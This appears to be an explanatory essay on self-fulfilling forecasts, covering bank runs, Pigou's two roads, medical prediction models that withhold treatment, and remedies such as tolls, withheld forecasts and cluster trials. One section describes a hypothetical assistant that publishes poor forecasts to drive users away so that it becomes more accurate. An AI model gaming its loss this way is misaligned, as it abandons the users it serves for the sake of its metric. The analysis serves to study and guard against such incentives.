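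The Brier loss is the same at forecasts of 10% and 90%, but it is lowest when the assistant announces that a run is certain. Proper scores reward predictable outcomes, and here the assistant can make the outcome more predictable with a high forecast than with a low one. Announcing 100% instead of 90% raises the chance of a run by 4.6 points, while announcing 0% instead of 10% lowers it by only 1.9 points. The logarithmic score also favors a high forecast, with its optimum at about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely. Hudson gives an extreme example of this incentive, noting that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

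The tie is a coincidence of these numbers. If the highest self-fulfilling forecast were 95% instead of 90%, its Brier loss would be 0.0475, and an assistant that had to choose among accurate forecasts would score best by predicting the near-certain run.

Proper scores also work against moderate outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one self-fulfilling forecast is a weighted average of others, at least one of those others has a better expected score. The 60% forecast is such an average, with a weight of 37.5% on the 10% forecast and 62.5% on the 90% forecast. This would be a drawback if the middle outcome were the good one. Suppose the same formula describes the share of students who take a night bus, and students prefer to ride when others do. At 10% the operator cancels the service, and at 90% the bus leaves people behind. A 60% share suits everyone, but an assistant trained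 on a strictly proper score would not choose that forecast.

Repeated retraining moves any starting forecast below 60% to 10% and any above 60% to 90%, so it does not lead to 60% either. From 30%, the successive forecasts are 24.6%, 19.5%, 15.5% and 12.7%. From 70%, they are 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and they keep rising towards 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than letting an AI system pick the self-fulfilling forecast with the best score, because with retraining the system does not optimise the choice for any goal. However, the lack of optimisation does not make savers any better off when the forecast reaches 90%.

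### When the only accurate forecast is a poor one

A designer can avoid the 90% equilibrium because a better one exists. But in a two-road example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, the only equilibrium makes the average trip longer than it needs to be.

Road A always takes one hour. Road B takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. Road B is faster whenever anyone uses road A, so in equilibrium everyone takes road B and the trip takes an hour. An assistant that forecasts that 100% of drivers will take road B is exactly right, if drivers choose road B when the times are equal.

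The average time for all drivers is x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = x² − x + 1, which is lowest at x = 0.5. Half the drivers then need 30 minutes and half need an hour, for an average of 45 minutes. Nobody would be worse off than in the equilibrium, and half would save 30 minutes. But an assistant cannot achieve this by forecasting 50%, because every driver would read that road B takes 30 minutes and choose it.

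The *price of anarchy* measures this kind of waste. In this example, it is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total travel time, which is 1/0.75, or about 1.33. It can be much higher if congestion sets in more abruptly. If road B takes x⁴ hours, drivers still take an hour at equilibrium, but the average would be 28 minutes if two thirds of them took road B, so the price of anarchy is 2.15.

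Geiger and colleagues see their first theorem as a way to apply research on the price of anarchy to predictive assistants. If accurate forecasts lead to equilibria, any known limit on how bad those equilibria can be also applies to the outcomes an accurate assistant produces. The designer needs to know how much worse each option gets as more people use it, but not what each user prefers.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

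In medicine, a forecast can affect whether a patient receives treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A medical centre wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy, which has side effects. It trains a model on its records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it would have helped.

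The following invented survival rates show what happens to the accuracy measures. The two groups are equally large, and the centre previously treated everyone.

| Tumour | Six-month survival with radiotherapy | Six-month survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

The model learns to forecast 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second. If the centre treats only patients with a forecast above 50%, survival in the second group falls to 20%. Medical researchers often judge a model by its *discrimination*, the chance that it gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the groups has doubled. Someone who monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model had improved, even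 though average survival had fallen from 50% to 40%.

A calibration check does detect the change, since the model still forecasts 40% survival for patients who now survive 20% of the time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple setting with two groups of patients, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one. They prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated after doctors start using it, then either it changed no treatment decisions or it changed them only where the treatment has no effect. A model that is useful for treatment decisions in this setting must therefore lose its calibration.

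Retraining removes this warning sign. The retrained model forecasts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, the centre continues to withhold radiotherapy, and 20% of these patients survive. The forecast is self-fulfilling, and its distance from the outcome distribution is zero. If the centre's threshold were 30% instead of 50%, forecasts of 40% and 20% would both be self-fulfilling, and the choice between them would decide whether a fifth of these patients lived or died. The first theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that a user's own choice does not change the forecast quantity, and a doctor's choice changes the patient's survival.

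Accuracy can also fall because a model is helping people. Suppose a model identifies people with a 20% risk of a heart attack, and doctors give them a drug that halves it. Heart attacks become harder to predict because the high-risk group's risk is now closer to everyone else's. If a hospital withdrew the model for its poor accuracy, more people would have heart attacks. Conversely, a harmful model can maintain or improve its discrimination, which is its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that this can happen without extreme treatment effects. The simulations had no real patients, so they do not indicate how common such models are.

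#### Evidence from intensive care

Real doctors face a similar problem when they decide whether to continue life support after a cardiac arrest. If they withdraw it because they expect a patient to die, the death appears to confirm their expectation. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such patients might have recovered, using data on 2,391 unresponsive patients admitted to one centre between 2010 and 2022. For 1,431 of them, the outcome with full treatment was unknown because they died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

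Elmer and colleagues showed each of these cases to small groups drawn from 38 international experts. The experts saw brain scans and other records and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

| Chance of recovery | At least one expert considered it this high | All experts considered it this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of patients | 15.9% |
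| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The experts disagreed about many patients and rarely all saw a substantial chance of recovery. Their typical estimate was below 1%. They were also judging something nobody can observe, they knew the patients had died, and the decisions had been made by doctors, not a trained model. Still, a model trained on such records would treat all of these deaths as unavoidable. Suppose 5% of patients with a certain scan result would recover with continued treatment, but doctors always withdraw it. The records then show no survivors, so the model forecasts a 0% chance of recovery, and the forecast stays accurate as long as doctors follow it.

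*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) argues that the underlying problem with self-fulfilling predictions is that they prevent doctors from learning. This applies even when the patient would have died anyway, because the doctors cannot find that out. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) illustrates how the damage can grow. A hospital offers a form of lung support only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, and the model puts some patients with stem-cell transplants below that line. If lung support later improves enough to save them, the hospital never notices, because none of them receive it.

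As one remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This helps only if some uninfluenced outcomes remain, and none do if doctors withdrew life support from every patient with a certain scan result. Researchers then need data on patients whose treatment continued, such as those Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed at several centres for *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*.

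A conditional forecast would have prevented the mistake with radiotherapy. A doctor who reads that a patient's chance of survival is 40% with treatment and 20% without it can see that the treatment works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that make such forecasts. These models require either large randomised trials or records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues also propose utility-based scores to address forecasts that are correct but harmful.

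### An assistant that drives users away

Geiger and colleagues mention another way an assistant could become more accurate at its users' expense. It might learn that if it publishes poor forecasts for a while, people stop using it, and the crowd becomes easier to predict because nobody reacts to the forecast.

They add that driving users away would never be as good for the assistant as a Nash equilibrium, since a self-fulfilling forecast already has a loss of zero. But a real assistant never gets to zero. Suppose its daily loss is 0.01 with users and would be 0.002 without them, and that driving them away takes 30 days at a daily loss of 0.04. Those 30 days add 0.9 to the total loss, and each later day saves 0.008, so the assistant makes up for that after about 113 more days. Training would reward this if it minimised the total loss over a year, but not if it scored each forecast only on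 its own day. The operator can also track the number of users, since better accuracy is no sign that the assistant is helping anyone if users are leaving.

### Choosing among accurate forecasts

If several forecasts are self-fulfilling, a designer can choose a good one without publishing anything false. The simplest way is to choose a starting forecast from which retraining leads to the good one. In the bank example, retraining from any starting forecast below 60% leads to a forecast of 10%.

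Starting the forecast just below 60% is risky because chance can push it above 60%. Suppose the newspaper uses one shared forecast for many similar small banks. After each outcome, it moves the forecast a tenth of the way to 100% if there was a run, or to 0% if there wasn't. From 55%, two runs in a row would take the forecast above 60%, and this happens about one time in three. From 10%, it would take eight runs in a row.

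Past records can be a bad starting point for forecasts. If 70% of these banks had runs during a crisis, an assistant that starts by forecasting a 70% chance of a run will be nearly right on the first day, and its forecasts will then rise towards 90%. Even if the crisis has ended by then, the forecasts will keep the runs going.

The designer can instead estimate the response function, find all the self-fulfilling forecasts and publish the one that scores highest on a stated welfare measure. This requires much less knowledge of welfare than training on welfare directly, because the measure only has to rank a few candidates. Almost any measure that counts bank runs as harmful ranks the 10% forecast first.

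Judging whether the equilibrium is a good one requires knowing the response function far from the current forecast, and experiments to learn this can be dangerous. If the newspaper published 70% to see how savers react, the chance of a bank run would be 71.8%. A cafeteria or a bus company can try such forecasts with little risk. For a bank, the designer would have to start with low forecasts and raise them cautiously, or rely on evidence from other banks.

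Ordinary retraining may also move the forecast away from a good equilibrium, such as the 60% share on the night bus. When this is known, the assistant can adjust its forecast in the opposite direction. Suppose it forecasts 62% and the outcome is 62.4%. Ordinary retraining would raise the forecast, but lowering it by the same 0.4 points, to 61.6%, brings it closer to 60%. Each repetition reduces the remaining distance by roughly a fifth. However, if the designer has misjudged how strongly students react, the same rule can drive the forecast away from an equilibrium that ordinary retraining would have reached.

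A designer who cared only about preventing runs could go further and publish a false forecast. In this example, a forecast of just under 1% would bring the chance of a run to 8.1%, the lowest that any forecast can produce and about two points below the honest 10%. The gain would probably not last, because savers who noticed that runs were ten times as common as forecast would stop believing the newspaper, including its real warnings.

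### Changing the incentives or withholding the forecast

Pigou's roads have only one accurate forecast, so choosing among accurate forecasts can't help there. A toll can change the equilibrium. When the share of drivers on road B is x, each additional driver there delays the others by a total of x hours, which is 30 minutes at the best split, with half the drivers on each road. If the road authority charges a toll on road B that drivers value at 30 minutes, then at that split the drive and toll on road B are together equivalent to the hour that road A takes, so a forecast of 50% matches an equilibrium.

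Two problems remain. First, as with the crowd of identical cafeteria users, the forecast is self-fulfilling only if drivers' tastes vary a little. Second, the toll exactly cancels the time saved by drivers on road B, who drive for 30 minutes and pay the equivalent of 30 more, while the others still drive for an hour. Drivers benefit only if the authority returns the money to them. If it divides the money equally, each driver receives the equivalent of 15 minutes, which lowers everyone's combined time and toll from 60 minutes to 45.

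A small incentive can remove a bad equilibrium that is fragile. In the bank example, the chance of a run exceeds the forecast by at most 2.2 percentage points for forecasts between 60% and 90%. Suppose the government guarantees part of people's savings, and this lowers the chance of a run by 3 points whatever the newspaper publishes. The self-fulfilling forecasts at 60% and 90% then disappear, leaving only one at 5.6%. Retraining reaches it from any starting forecast, though slowly from high ones.

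Another possibility is to assign people to options. Geiger and colleagues describe research on bike sharing that combines occupancy information with random assignment to balance demand between stations. This can work if users lose little by complying. On Pigou's roads, a driver assigned to road A at the best split would save 30 minutes by ignoring the instruction, so the authority would have to enforce it.

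The operator can also withhold the forecast. Suppose that without one, half the drivers take road A out of habit and the average trip takes 45 minutes. If an assistant publishes travel times, drivers on road A switch to road B until the trip takes an hour on either road. Switching saves them no time and adds 30 minutes for the drivers already on road B, so an accurate forecast is worse here than none. But even without a forecast, the habit may not last, since drivers who try road B once will discover that it is faster.

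In the bank example, whether to publish a forecast depends on how likely a run is without one. If the chance is 5%, withholding is better than anything the newspaper could publish, because no forecast lowers the chance below 8.1%. If it is 20%, publishing a forecast of 10% halves the risk. The designer can estimate the chance of a run without a forecast only by comparing places or periods with and without one. Withholding also deprives people of information they might need for other decisions, such as whether to keep their life savings in one bank, and these calculations don't include that loss.

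### Who decides, and what to monitor

Choosing a welfare measure is easy when one equilibrium is better for everyone, as it is for savers in the bank example. The operator can make and explain that choice. In the two-user cafeteria game, the equilibria have the same total payoff, and choosing between them means deciding who eats at noon. The users are better placed than the operator to agree on a rule, such as taking turns. The assistant can follow such a rule and still publish an accurate forecast every day.

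Tolls and guarantees need a public authority, since a forecaster cannot impose them. In medicine, a threshold for treatment determines which patients go untreated, so clinicians and patients should have a say in it before anyone trains the model. In all these cases, a forecaster that gains from one of the equilibria should not choose between them alone. For example, a newspaper that sells more copies during a bank run has a reason to prefer the 90% forecast, which would also be accurate.

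Judging an equilibrium also requires knowing whether people are better off, which existing checks often do not cover. *From algorithms to action* (2024) warns that guidelines for validating cancer models do not protect against models that are accurate in validation but harmful in use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly criticize regulators, reporting that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency concentrates on predictive performance after a model's launch.

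They suggest monitoring patient outcomes and changes in treatment decisions, including in subgroups chosen in advance. In the radiotherapy example, a hospital that tracked fast-growing tumours separately would see survival among those patients fall by 20 points, while the average over all patients fell by only 10. A cafeteria could similarly track total waiting time, how many people leave without eating, and whether customers who don't use the app wait longer than before.

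Since comparisons before and after a launch can mislead, van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a *cluster randomised trial* as the best test. Researchers randomly choose which doctors see the model's forecasts, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 40%, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 385 in each group. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so a trial that randomises doctors needs more patients. With 20 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes for the same doctor's patients, each group would need about 750 patients and 38 doctors.

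A company with many cafeterias could use the same design by publishing forecasts in a random half of them. It could then compare the two groups' waiting times and their answers to a short survey on whether people ate when they wanted to. If the forecasts were accurate but neither waits nor meal times improved, the app's only effect would be to let customers know how long they would queue.
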